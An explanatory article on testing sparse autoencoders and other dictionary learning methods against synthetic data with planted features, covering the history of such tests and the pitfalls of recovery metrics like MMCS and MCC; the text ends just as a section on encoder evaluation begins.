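# Testing Dictionary Learning on Synthetic Data with Known Sparse Features

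## What are planted features, and why test a dictionary on them?

Dictionary learning methods take a large set of vectors and look for a fixed set of directions, called the dictionary, such that each vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. Neuroscientists took up the idea in the 1990s as a model of vision. More recently, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, have applied it to the internal signals of language models. They hope that each direction will correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or legal language.

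When a dictionary learning method returns 70,000 directions from a language model, nobody can check them against the directions the model really uses, because no list of those exists. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) count this missing ground truth among the main obstacles to better methods, since without it a researcher can see that a method scores badly but cannot find out why.

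A test with planted features avoids the problem by using synthetic data. The experimenter chooses some directions, which are the planted features, and builds activations from them. The experimenter then trains a dictionary on those activations alone and checks how many of the planted features appear in it.

### Features as directions

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of a neural network produces for one input. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, the list for each word or word fragment has 2,304 entries, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

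"Feature" is harder to define. People mean properties like "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three definitions and tentatively adopts one, which is roughly that a feature is a property that would get its own neuron if the network had enough neurons.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a network represents each such concept as a single direction in activation space. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write the activation as an approximate sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. The concepts themselves need not be simple. For example, whether a text is in French may be a complicated function of its letters, but the hypothesis is only that a given amount of Frenchness adds that amount of one fixed direction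 to the activation.

If a layer has more features than dimensions, their arrows cannot all be at right angles to one another. This arrangement is called superposition. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest interesting case, which is three features in a plane. Three arrows of length 1 can be placed at 120° to each other, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three arrows are 2, −1 and −1. Replacing the negative numbers with zero gives 2, 0 and 0, so the strengths of all three features are recovered exactly from an activation of two numbers.

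It works less well when several features are on at once. With the first two features both on at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right features read at half their strength. With all three on equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when nothing is on, so no method could tell those cases apart. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once. Single neurons are poor units of analysis here because the horizontal coordinate changes whenever any of the three features does.

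Older techniques such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. They could never list all three arrows.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual way to look for a longer list is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its own input. For an activation x it computes

z = σ(E x + e)

x̂ = W z + b

The encoder matrix E turns the activation into m numbers, e is a list of offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. The output is z, whose m entries are the latents. The decoder matrix W has one column for each latent, usually of length 1, and these columns are the learned dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the columns, each multiplied by its latent, plus a constant b. The dictionary usually has far more columns than the activation has dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse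 Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 latents for Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a ratio of 32.

Training adjusts E, e, W and b to make the following quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, S, measures how much of the dictionary the SAE is using, and λ sets its weight. The common versions of the SAE differ in how they enforce sparsity, as Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, set out:

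- L1 SAEs use the sum of the latents' sizes as S, which also shrinks latents that ought to be large.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest latents on each sample and zero the rest, with no need for S.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest latents across a whole batch, k per sample on average, so that one sample can use more than another.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, zero whatever falls below it, and penalise the number of active latents directly.

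Researchers usually report two figures for a trained SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on one sample. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and an SAE that always returned the mean would get 0.

The true features don't appear in any of these formulas. Korznikov and colleagues call it a fundamental premise of the method that the columns of W will line up with the network's own directions if reconstruction and sparsity are both good. That premise has to be tested empirically. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an early trial on planted features, reports that it had seemed quite possible that an SAE would reconstruct the data well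 and still miss the features.

### How to plant features

A generator is a recipe for one artificial activation:

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + μ + ε

The d's are the N planted features, which the experimenter fixes once at the start. The c's are their strengths in a given sample, and most of them are zero. The constant vector μ and the random noise ε are optional. Apart from those two terms, this procedure generates data as the linear representation hypothesis describes, and the experimenter has a record of every quantity in it.

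The experimenter chooses the number of dimensions and features, how often each feature fires, and how strongly. Each feature's direction is usually a vector of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution and rescaled to length 1. Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√n in n dimensions, or 0.14 for 50 dimensions and 0.04 for 768. Features often fire independently of one another, and the expected number active in a sample is the sum of their firing rates. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' two settings, 3,200 features each fire at a rate of 0.00625, for an average of 20 per sample.

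There is little agreement about strengths. Elhage and colleagues drew them uniformly between 0 and 1 and said that the choice was arbitrary. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has an exponential distribution with a floor under it. There is also a floor in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of latents that stop firing. A floor makes the task easier, because a feature that is barely on is hard to tell from the interference of its neighbours. Three recent generators show the spread in scale:

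| Generator | Dimensions | Planted features | Active per sample | Strength when active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* | 50 | 100 | exactly 5 | size of a normal draw, plus 0.5 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 on average | log-normal, median 1 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 34 on average | normal, with means from 5 down to 4 |

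None of the three adds random noise. The overlap between directions already makes the data messy, and it is the only source of mess in Korznikov and colleagues' equation.

One sample is small enough to do by hand. Take 4 dimensions and 6 features. Four of the planted directions lie along the axes, from d₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) to d₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1), and the other two are diagonal: d₅ = (½, ½, ½, ½) and d₆ = (½, −½, ½, −½). All six have length 1. Suppose the coin tosses switch on features 2 and 5, with strengths 3 and 2. Then

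x = 3 × (0, 1, 0, 0) + 2 × (½, ½, ½, ½) = (1, 4, 1, 1)

The SAE receives only (1, 4, 1, 1). The experimenter keeps the strengths (0, 3, 0, 0, 2, 0) and the six directions hidden from it.

A dictionary made of the planted directions can rebuild this sample with two latents whose sizes add up to 5. The four axis directions can also rebuild it perfectly, as 1, 4, 1 and 1, but that takes four latents and a total of 7, so a sparsity term would favour the planted directions whether it counts latents or sums them. However, a single column pointing along (1, 4, 1, 1) can rebuild the sample with one latent of size 4.4, so on this sample the sparsity term would favour that column over the planted directions. The column loses this advantage once the data include samples in which feature 2 fires without feature 5, or the two fire in other proportions, because it then points the wrong way. This is why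 these tests use so many samples (a million in the 50-dimensional set-up, 200 million in the 768-dimensional one), and why it matters how independently the features fire.

Having the right directions is not enough to get the right strengths. The dot products of x with d₂ and d₅ are 4 and 3.5, but the true strengths are 3 and 2. The dot products are too high because the two directions overlap. An encoder with its own rows can correct for this. For example, the row (−⅓, 1, −⅓, −⅓) returns exactly 3 for feature 2. The experimenter has kept both lists, so the test can compare the learned columns with the planted directions and the latents' firing with the true firing. Most headline results are about the columns, often measured by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which averages, over planted features, the cosine similarity with the closest learned direction.

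### Judging a dictionary without an answer key

Researchers have also judged learned dictionaries in two other ways, both using real data. In neuroscience, they compare dictionary vectors with the receptive fields of cells in the brain, the patterns of light and dark that best drive each cell. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* recounts how Olshausen and Field trained a network to rebuild natural images with few active units, and the units came to resemble simple cells in V1, the primary visual cortex.

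Ruslim, Spencer and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, using a simulated patch of V1 that had learned from photographs. They fitted Gabor functions, which are striped patches that fade towards the edges, to its 400 excitatory neurons. The fit was close for 369 of them, and their shapes fell in the same region as shapes recorded from cats and macaques, although the recordings also covered regions where the model had no neurons.

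The value of such a match depends on the recordings. Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, compared a model in which overlapping parts of an image add up with one in which they hide each other. Both produced plenty of Gabor-like fields, but only the hiding version reliably produced round, "globular" fields in about the proportion found in macaques. Earlier experiments had hardly reported globular fields, presumably because they searched for cells with bars and gratings, so the ordinary additive dictionary matched the older recordings better than the newer ones. The standard for comparison may well change again, since *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization* reports that many neurons in the upper layer of macaque V1 respond to complex patterns and not just to edges. Even a perfect match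 would be evidence about the brain and wouldn't show that the dictionary had found the true components of photographs, because no list of those components exists, just as none exists for language models.

Dictionaries trained on language models are commonly judged by automated interpretability. One model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description, and the score reflects how well a model can predict the latent's firing from that description. This method works on the networks people care about, but a good score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained baseline SAEs with the decoder or the encoder frozen at random values, or with the decoder held close to its random start. These baselines scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Shi and colleagues point out that the rest of each baseline still learned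 from the data, so the comparison does not show that training is useless. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that SAE quality scores are also broadly similar for random and trained language models. This is probably because text is full of regularities, and a latent can follow one of them whether or not the network uses it.

Models trained on chess or Othello transcripts offer a middle ground, because the state of the board is known. In one study that Shi and colleagues review, the best chess SAEs scored 0.85 on reconstructing the board from latents, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a random network. The experimenter knows which properties the network should track, but not which directions it uses for them or what else it tracks.

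Only the planted test has a complete set of correct answers, because the experimenter chose the features and made them directions in the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations between them or the degree of superposition to match a real language model, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model. They treat their benchmark as a lower bound because a method that fails when features truly are directions has little hope where they may not be. This argument holds as long as the synthetic data are no harder than real data in other respects. If the generator packs its directions more tightly than a language model does, or makes its features fire more weakly, a method could fail on the benchmark and still work on the language model.

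## Where does the test come from, and what did the first successes show?

Tests with planted features are older than sparse autoencoders. In the 1990s, researchers who modelled vision tried their learning rules on artificial images before using photographs, and engineers later used the same idea to compare algorithms. The tests came back in 2022, when superposition led people to wonder whether any simple method could find a dictionary with more directions than dimensions.

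### Bars, pixels and gratings

Peter Földiák posed one of the first such problems in 1990. *Unsupervised learning of generative and discriminative weights encoding elementary image components* (Spratling, 2012) gives the standard version. Each image is an 8 by 8 grid of pixels, and each of 16 possible bars (the eight rows and eight columns) appears in it independently with probability 1/8. Images contain two bars on average, and about one in eight is blank. Pixels under a bar are 1 and all others are 0. The network receives only the images, and it succeeds if it learns a separate unit for each bar.

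There is no superposition here, since 16 features fit easily into 64 dimensions. The bars also don't combine strictly by addition, because a pixel where a row crosses a column is 1 instead of 2.

Spratling's own network, a model of the visual cortex with 24 units, recovered all 16 bars in each of 25 trials after training on 400 images. Several earlier algorithms had also reached a perfect score, so the standard version could no longer show which of the good methods was better. Spratling then took a smaller version with ten bars and made it harder by flipping a tenth of the pixels at random. The learned weights matched 9.6 to 9.8 of the ten bars on average, although in every trial each bar shown alone still activated a different unit most strongly. Spratling warned that the bars problem is so unlike most real tasks that a good score on it probably won't predict a good score elsewhere.

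*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) used planted components for a different purpose. Its learning rule starts from a random dictionary. For each image, it finds the strengths that minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, then slightly adjusts the dictionary to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field got similar results with three penalties: the absolute size of each strength and two curves that flatten out for large strengths.

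Before giving the rule any photographs, they ran it on three artificial datasets. The components of the first were single pixels, whose strengths came from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero, so most strengths were small but few would have been exactly zero. The second used gratings, which are striped patterns that cover the whole image. The third used Gabor functions, the fading striped patches described earlier, which overlapped and so were not at right angles to one another. The learned dictionary recovered the components in all three cases, but the evidence is a set of pictures, with no numerical score.

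This worked as a control for the main experiment on patches of natural scenes, which gave edge-like patterns resembling the receptive fields of V1 simple cells. The same learning rule had returned single pixels from one dataset and image-wide gratings from another, so the edge-like patterns must depend partly on the photographs and not only on the rule.

### K-SVD and a pass mark

Ten years later, Aharon, Elad and colleagues ran a quantitative test in *K-SVD*. By then, researchers customarily tried new dictionary learning algorithms on synthetic signals first, and Aharon and colleagues say they are following earlier papers.

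K-SVD alternates between two steps. The first keeps the dictionary fixed and looks for a few columns that rebuild each signal well. The original paper uses orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that picks columns one at a time. The second step updates the columns in turn. For each column, the algorithm takes the signals that currently use it, subtracts what the other columns contribute to them, and replaces the column with the single direction that best fits the remainder, updating its strength in each of those signals at the same time. It finds this direction with a standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, which gives the method its name. Signals that don't use the column are left out because including them would fill in strengths that ought to be zero.

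The test started with a table of random numbers with 20 rows and 50 columns, each column rescaled to length 1. The columns were the planted features, 50 of them in 20 dimensions. Each of the 1,500 signals combined three features chosen at random, with noise added at one of four levels, including none. Each feature appeared in about 90 signals. There are 19,600 ways to choose three features from 50, so the signals covered fewer than one in twelve of the possible combinations.

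A planted feature counted as found if, for the closest learned column,

1 − |cosine| < 0.01

The test uses the absolute value of the cosine because a direction and its opposite are equally good answers. The threshold corresponds to an angle of about 8°. If a learned column is the planted feature plus one tenth of another feature at right angles to it, the cosine is 0.995 and the column passes. With one fifth of the other feature, the cosine drops to 0.981 and the column fails.

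Aharon and colleagues ran 50 trials at each noise level, counted the successes, and reported that K-SVD performed better than two other methods. One of these, the Method of Optimal Directions, updates the whole dictionary at once while keeping the strengths fixed. This comparison is fairly clean, since both algorithms started from the same kind of dictionary, used the same greedy method to find strengths, and ran for at most 80 rounds. The second, a probabilistic method by Rao and Kreutz-Delgado, finds strengths in its own way, so either that or its dictionary update could explain the difference. It also came closer to K-SVD when the researchers planted only 30 features and let it run for longer.

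K-SVD had some help that a real dataset would not provide. The authors fixed the number of columns per signal at three, the true number. They also recommend replacing any column that few signals use with a poorly represented signal, reasoning that all columns should be equally important. The columns were equally important in this synthetic data because the authors had chosen the combinations at random. In a language model, a column that few inputs use might be a rare feature.

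### Sparse autoencoders on planted features

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge used the test in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a report from the AI safety company Conjecture. A few months earlier, Elhage and colleagues had argued that networks store features in superposition. Sharkey and colleagues wanted to know whether an SAE with an L1 penalty, one of the simplest methods available, could recover features stored this way.

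The researchers used 512 random directions in 256 dimensions as the features. Active features had strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To choose which features were active, the researchers drew correlated random numbers, one for each feature, and converted them to values between 0 and 1. They multiplied these by a factor that shrank exponentially down the list, so that early features fired more often than late ones, and rescaled the results so that five features were active in each sample on average. They then turned each feature on or off independently, using its rescaled value as the probability that it was on.

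The correlations were supposed to make some features fire together, as features in a language model surely do. But a reader pointed out that the procedure correlates only the features' probabilities of firing. Once those are known, learning that one feature is on gives no information about whether another is. Sharkey agreed. So this first success came on features with unequal firing rates, but it is doubtful that the test covered co-firing.

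The SAE had 512 latents unless the authors varied the number. Its loss, in the notation used earlier, with n dimensions and m latents, was

(1/n) ‖x − x̂‖² + (α/m) (sum of the latents)

The researchers trained many SAEs with different values of α and compared each dictionary with the planted features by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). Recovery was good for α between about 0.03 and 0.3. Above that range, too few latents fired. Below it, the SAE could reconstruct the data well and still recover the features poorly, so low reconstruction error is not enough to show that a dictionary is right. The researchers were slightly surprised that recovery worked as well as it did.

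It helps to see what a penalty of this size does to a single feature. Multiplying the loss by n turns it into the standard form, with λ = αn/m. Here that is α/2, so the good range for λ is about 0.015 to 0.15. If a feature of strength s fires alone and its column points the right way, the best value a for its latent minimises

(s − a)² + λa

The measured strength of a feature is a = s − λ/2, where s is its true strength. At λ = 0.15, the top of the good range, every reading is therefore 0.075 too low, and a feature weaker than 0.075 doesn't register. Sharkey later listed this systematic underestimate among the method's unsolved problems. It doesn't affect MMCS, which compares only directions.

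The SAE still recovered nearly all the planted features when its dictionary had between one and eight times as many latents as there were features, and MMCS fell only slowly as the dictionary grew. This was encouraging because nobody knows how many features a real network has, and the result suggests that guessing too high does little harm.

Larger dictionaries needed a larger α, and the authors concluded that users of the method would have to search over dictionary size and α together. Much of this seems to come from their dividing the L1 term in the loss by the number of latents. A dictionary of 4,096 latents therefore has λ = α/16, and needs an α eight times as large as a dictionary of 512 for the same penalty strength. One reader had found it odd that useless extra columns should change the point at which the penalty becomes too strong. Sharkey later called the division "pretty silly"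 and said it had made good settings harder to find than necessary.

### Choosing the settings without the answer key

Conjecture found the good settings by checking every trained dictionary against the planted features. The results show that good settings exist and aren't rare. Researchers can't run this check on a language model, so Conjecture looked for other quantities they could use to find good settings.

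One candidate was the number of dead latents, those that had not fired in the last 500 training batches. On the synthetic data, almost none appeared while the dictionary was no larger than the set of planted features. They appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. One could therefore look for the largest dictionary and strongest penalty that still give no dead latents. On the synthetic data, that dictionary had exactly 512 latents and an α of 0.177, well inside the good range.

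Another usable guide to choosing the sparsity penalty α was what the researchers called loss stickiness. As α rises, the reconstruction error hardly changes over a certain range, then jumps. The sparsity term has a similar flat range. Recovery was good where the two ranges overlapped. The researchers found it harder to determine the right dictionary size.

The last proxy was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. Dictionaries that find the true features should agree, while those that don't can be wrong in different ways. Suppose there are 512 true features. Two SAEs with 512 latents each should both find them and therefore agree. An SAE with too few latents can learn only blends of features or the most common ones, so it agrees less well with a larger SAE. If one SAE has 512 latents and the other has more, agreement stays high because the extra latents die and don't count in the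 comparison. If both have more than 512, the smaller one also has dead latents, which match nothing in particular, so agreement falls slightly. Agreement with larger dictionaries should therefore peak at the true number of features, and it did on the synthetic data.

All three proxies worked on the synthetic data they were based on. Whether they would work on a network depended on how closely that data resembled the network's activations.

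### The small transformer

The authors then trained their own small language model, a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They trained SAEs with up to 102,400 latents on activations from its MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately.

The plots differed from the synthetic ones. No latents died, even in the largest dictionaries. The loss showed where the penalty became too strong but had no clear peak to indicate the right dictionary size. Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, so dictionaries of different sizes had often learned quite different directions. The authors said they could not be sure they had found the right settings.

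Taken at face value, the absence of dead latents implied that the model held more than 100,000 features, or 400 for each of the 256 dimensions in its main channel. Sharkey and his coauthors called the evidence for this very weak. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because many people had read too much into it despite the warnings.

The report lists seven possible reasons for the mismatch. Two are about the SAEs, which may have been too small or may not have finished training. The others are ways in which the synthetic data could have been wrong:

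- A real feature may be spread over a range of directions instead of having a single one.
- Real activations may contain background noise, and the authors had added none.
- MLP activations are mostly positive, but the planted directions had as many negative entries as positive ones.
- Twice as many features as dimensions may be far too little superposition.
- The correlations and the spread of firing rates may not have been realistic. The authors had not tried different levels of correlation.

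Readers' main criticism concerned superposition. Several thought that two features per dimension was a very favourable ratio, and Sharkey accepted that real networks have much stronger interference between features, which probably explained a lot of the mismatch. But the ratio is only part of what made the task easy. Two random directions in 256 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.06, so five active features with strengths between 0 and 1 disturb the reading of another feature by roughly 0.08. Adding more features to the dataset doesn't change that figure as long as only five are active at once. Aharon and colleagues had a similar ratio, 2.5 features per dimension, but with three features active in only 20 dimensions, their features interfered with each other much more.

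Other readers questioned the data generator. One group asked why MLP activations should be expected to look like this and suggested studying their actual distribution first. Another reader noted that every planted feature had the same range of strengths, and Sharkey admitted there was no principled reason for that. A further suggestion was to run the method on data that wasn't built from a long list of features, such as a dozen clusters of points, to see whether it would report features anyway. The report has no such control. It would have been useful because a method that returns a tidy dictionary for any data would also return one for a language model that had no such features.

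In January and February 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge ran a second round of experiments, reported in *Minor sparse coding update*. They raised the ratio to eight features per dimension, made the firing rates fall off as a power law, and shrank the transformer until its main channel had 16 dimensions. They also stopped using loss stickiness as a proxy. Some of the resulting latents had a clear meaning, such as Greek letters or units of time and distance. In a random sample of 31, the researchers marked six as possibly responding to unrelated things, including one that fired on both equations and words about the brain.

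By June 2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* had successfully reproduced the synthetic half of the original work and published code, which Conjecture had kept private. It also mentions two other replications, one of them by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. Later that month, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* moved on to a language model, again a tiny one, with six layers and a 32-dimensional residual stream.

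In a later review of the report, Sharkey called its language model results underwhelming and strongly suspected that the SAEs had been undertrained. The amount of data is consistent with this. The team stored about 15 million activations, fewer than 150 for each latent in the largest dictionary, whereas the recent synthetic tests described earlier use 10,000 or more samples for each planted feature. Undertraining could also explain two of the strange plots, since some latents may not have had time to die, and there is no reason to expect two dictionaries that are still changing to agree. If Sharkey is right, the mismatch is weak evidence about the features of language models in either direction.

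## How is recovery scored, and what can each score hide?

Sharkey and colleagues scored their dictionaries by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), and Aharon and colleagues counted how many planted features had a close enough match in the learned dictionary. Both scores are easy to compute, but a dictionary can score well on either one and still be useless.

Take N planted features d₁ to d_N and M learned directions w₁ to w_M, all of length 1. Then

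MMCS = (1/N) × sum over i of [ max over j of (dᵢ · wⱼ) ]

Since every vector has length 1, the dot product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the planted features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both latents of a two-latent SAE have learned the direction (0.71, 0.71), which lies at 45° to each feature. Each feature's best cosine is 0.71, so the MMCS is 0.71, even though the SAE has recovered neither feature. If both latents point along (1, 0) instead, the best cosines are 1 and 0, so the MMCS is only 0.5, although the SAE has recovered one feature exactly.

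A similar thing happens in the six-feature example from the start, which has four planted directions along the axes and two diagonal ones. A dictionary of just the four axes scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 6 = 0.83, although it misses a third of the features. An equal blend of k features at right angles to one another has a cosine of 1/√k with each of them, which is 0.71 for two, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. A dictionary made entirely of blends can therefore have an MMCS of 0.7.

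### Which way the maximum runs

MMCS averages each planted feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent, so latents that aren't the best match for any feature don't affect the score. Suppose there are two planted features, and a dictionary contains both of their directions plus 100 junk latents at right angles to them. Its MMCS is 1.0. On synthetic data the junk is easy to spot because the true features are known, but a researcher who got the same dictionary from a language model would have 102 latents to interpret and no way of knowing which two to trust.

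Reversing the maximum means finding the closest planted feature to each latent and averaging over latents. The same dictionary then scores 2/102, or 0.02. But the reversed score can hide missed features. If every latent copies the same feature, the dictionary scores 1.0 even though it misses all the others. MMCS therefore measures how well the dictionary covers the planted features, while the reversed score measures how well its latents match them. If a paper reports a "mean max cosine" without naming the direction, readers can't tell which score it used.

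The direction of the comparison matters most when the dictionary has fewer latents than there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train SAEs with 4,096 latents on 16,384 planted features, because they expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than the network has features. An SAE that learned 4,096 of these features perfectly would have an MMCS of only about 0.35 when averaged over all the features, since the other 12,288 would have only accidental matches.

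### The chance floor

Those accidental matches aren't zero. Given enough random directions, one of them will land fairly near any feature.

The cosine between a feature and one random direction in d dimensions is roughly normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Korznikov and colleagues use a standard bound on the tail of this distribution, which says that the probability of a cosine above t is at most exp(−d t²/2). With M random directions, the expected number above t is then at most M × exp(−d t²/2). This equals 1 when

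t = √(2 ln M ÷ d)

so the best of M random directions should have a cosine of about this size.

Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test has 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. The natural logarithm of 3,200 is 8.07, so the formula gives √(16.14 ÷ 100) = 0.40. Because the bound is loose, this slightly overestimates the true average, which is near 0.35. Only about one feature in twenty has a random direction with a cosine similarity of 0.40 or higher. An MMCS of 0.4 here is therefore almost no evidence of learning.

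| Setting | Learned directions | Dimensions | Chance floor by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues, synthetic data | 512 | 256 | 0.22 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, synthetic data | 3,200 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 4,096 | 768 | 0.15 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 73,728 | 2,304 | 0.10 |

The floor set by chance depends on the number of directions only through its logarithm. When Sharkey and colleagues made their dictionary eight times larger, the floor rose from 0.22 to just 0.25, so chance can't explain why their wide dictionaries still scored well. The dimension matters much more, which is why a small toy model can produce high cosines by chance.

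Chanin and Garriga-Alonso derive the exact distribution of the largest cosine among many random directions and use it to measure how much their planted features overlap. They also give an approximation, √(ln N ÷ d), which omits a factor of 2 inside the square root. For their benchmark, this approximation gives 0.11, while the exact calculation gives 0.15 and the corrected approximation gives 0.16.

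The simplest precaution is to report the score of a random dictionary of the same size next to the trained dictionary's score. This takes seconds and works even when there is no known formula for the random baseline. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, did this on Gemma 2 2B for sparse probing, a common test that trains a small classifier on a handful of latents to detect a named property, such as the language of a text. Chanin replaced an SAE's weights with random ones and set the firing threshold so that L0 stayed at about 125. The random SAE reached an accuracy of 0.744, and the trained one 0.858. Guessing gives about 0.5, so the random SAE achieved about two thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

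### Thresholds

An average can hide whether a dictionary found half the features exactly or all of them badly. Many papers therefore report the share of planted features whose best cosine exceeds some threshold. Korznikov and colleagues use 0.8, which allows angles of up to about 37 degrees, while Aharon and colleagues used 0.99, which allows only about 8 degrees.

Suppose a learned direction is a planted feature plus a times a second feature at right angles to it. Its cosine with the planted feature is 1/√(1 + a²), which gives the largest a that still passes:

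| Cosine threshold | Angle | Largest share of a second feature that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 |

At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, a latent can contain three quarters as much of a second feature as of the first and still count as a recovery. That may be fine for noticing that a feature exists, but anyone who used the direction to edit a network would also change the second feature.

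At any of these thresholds, the pair of 45° latents recovers none of the features. In Korznikov and colleagues' simplest setting, where all features fire equally often, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a learned direction with cosine similarity above 0.8.

Chance doesn't explain even three such matches. By the bound above, the probability that 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions contain a match above 0.8 for any of the 3,200 features is less than one in seven million. Korznikov and colleagues put the probability that a whole random dictionary contains such a match for a given feature in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions below 10⁻³¹⁵. A threshold set well above the floor therefore removes the problem of chance matches, but it also treats a cosine of 0.79 like one of 0.35. A histogram of all N best cosines shows both the floor and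 the misses, and it takes up no more room than a bar chart of averages.

### Pairing features with latents

MMCS can also count one latent several times. If a dictionary has one latent at 45° to both of two planted features and a second latent unrelated to either, the MMCS is 0.71, because the first latent is the best match for both features.

One-to-one matching stops this. Each latent may pair with at most one feature, and the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems such as giving workers to jobs, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute

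MCC = (1 ÷ min(M, N)) × sum over matched pairs of |dᵢ · wⱼ|

With one-to-one matching, the example above scores (0.71 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.35, because one latent can no longer count for two features. But the dictionary with two identical 45° latents still scores 0.71, since each copy can pair with its own feature, so the matching doesn't detect blends.

The score also depends on the divisor. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, only 4,096 pairs count, so an SAE that learned 4,096 features perfectly would score 1.0. That is reasonable for judging how well the SAE used its latents, but it would be misleading as a measure of how much of the network the SAE had described.

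MCC stands for "mean correlation coefficient", although this version contains no correlations. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) does use correlations, in two ways. It correlates a planted direction with a learned direction, treating each as a list of numbers, and it correlates a feature's true strengths with a latent's activations across samples, which tests the encoder. These measure different things, so a reader who sees "MCC = 0.8" needs to know which was used.

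Even for directions, correlation and cosine can disagree, because correlation first subtracts the mean of each vector's entries. The directions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0.5 and a correlation of 0. For the diagonal feature (½, ½, ½, ½), correlation is undefined because all the entries are equal. Random directions in a large space have means near zero, so the choice hardly matters for them, but it would matter for the mostly positive activations of an MLP layer.

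Scores also differ in whether they keep the sign of the cosine. Korznikov and colleagues keep it, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the absolute value, as Aharon and colleagues did. The absolute value suits K-SVD, whose strengths may be negative. But an SAE's latents are normally zero or positive, so a column pointing exactly away from a feature can't add that feature to the reconstruction. Such a column still gets a perfect score under the absolute cosine.

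Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a score called uniqueness to detect duplicate latents. They match each latent to its closest planted feature, count the different features matched, and divide by the number of latents. The table below gives scores for five small dictionaries on two planted features at right angles. A latent equally close to both features is assigned to the first.

| Dictionary | MMCS | Reversed MMCS | Share above 0.8 | MCC | Uniqueness |
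|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the 45° blend | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| One blend, one unrelated latent | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| One true direction, twice | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both true directions, 100 junk latents | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Both directions reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

No single column ranks these dictionaries sensibly. MMCS and MCC both miss the junk features, and uniqueness is highest for the dictionary that points the wrong way. The share above 0.8 and one-to-one uniqueness would together catch all five.

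Shi and colleagues warn against comparing recovery figures across papers. Some figures are averages after one-to-one matching, while others are the share of features that score above a threshold, where two features may match the same latent. The papers also use different data generators.

### Does the latent fire when it should?

Everything so far concerns the decoder's columns. A dictionary score doesn't test the encoder, which decides when each latent fires.

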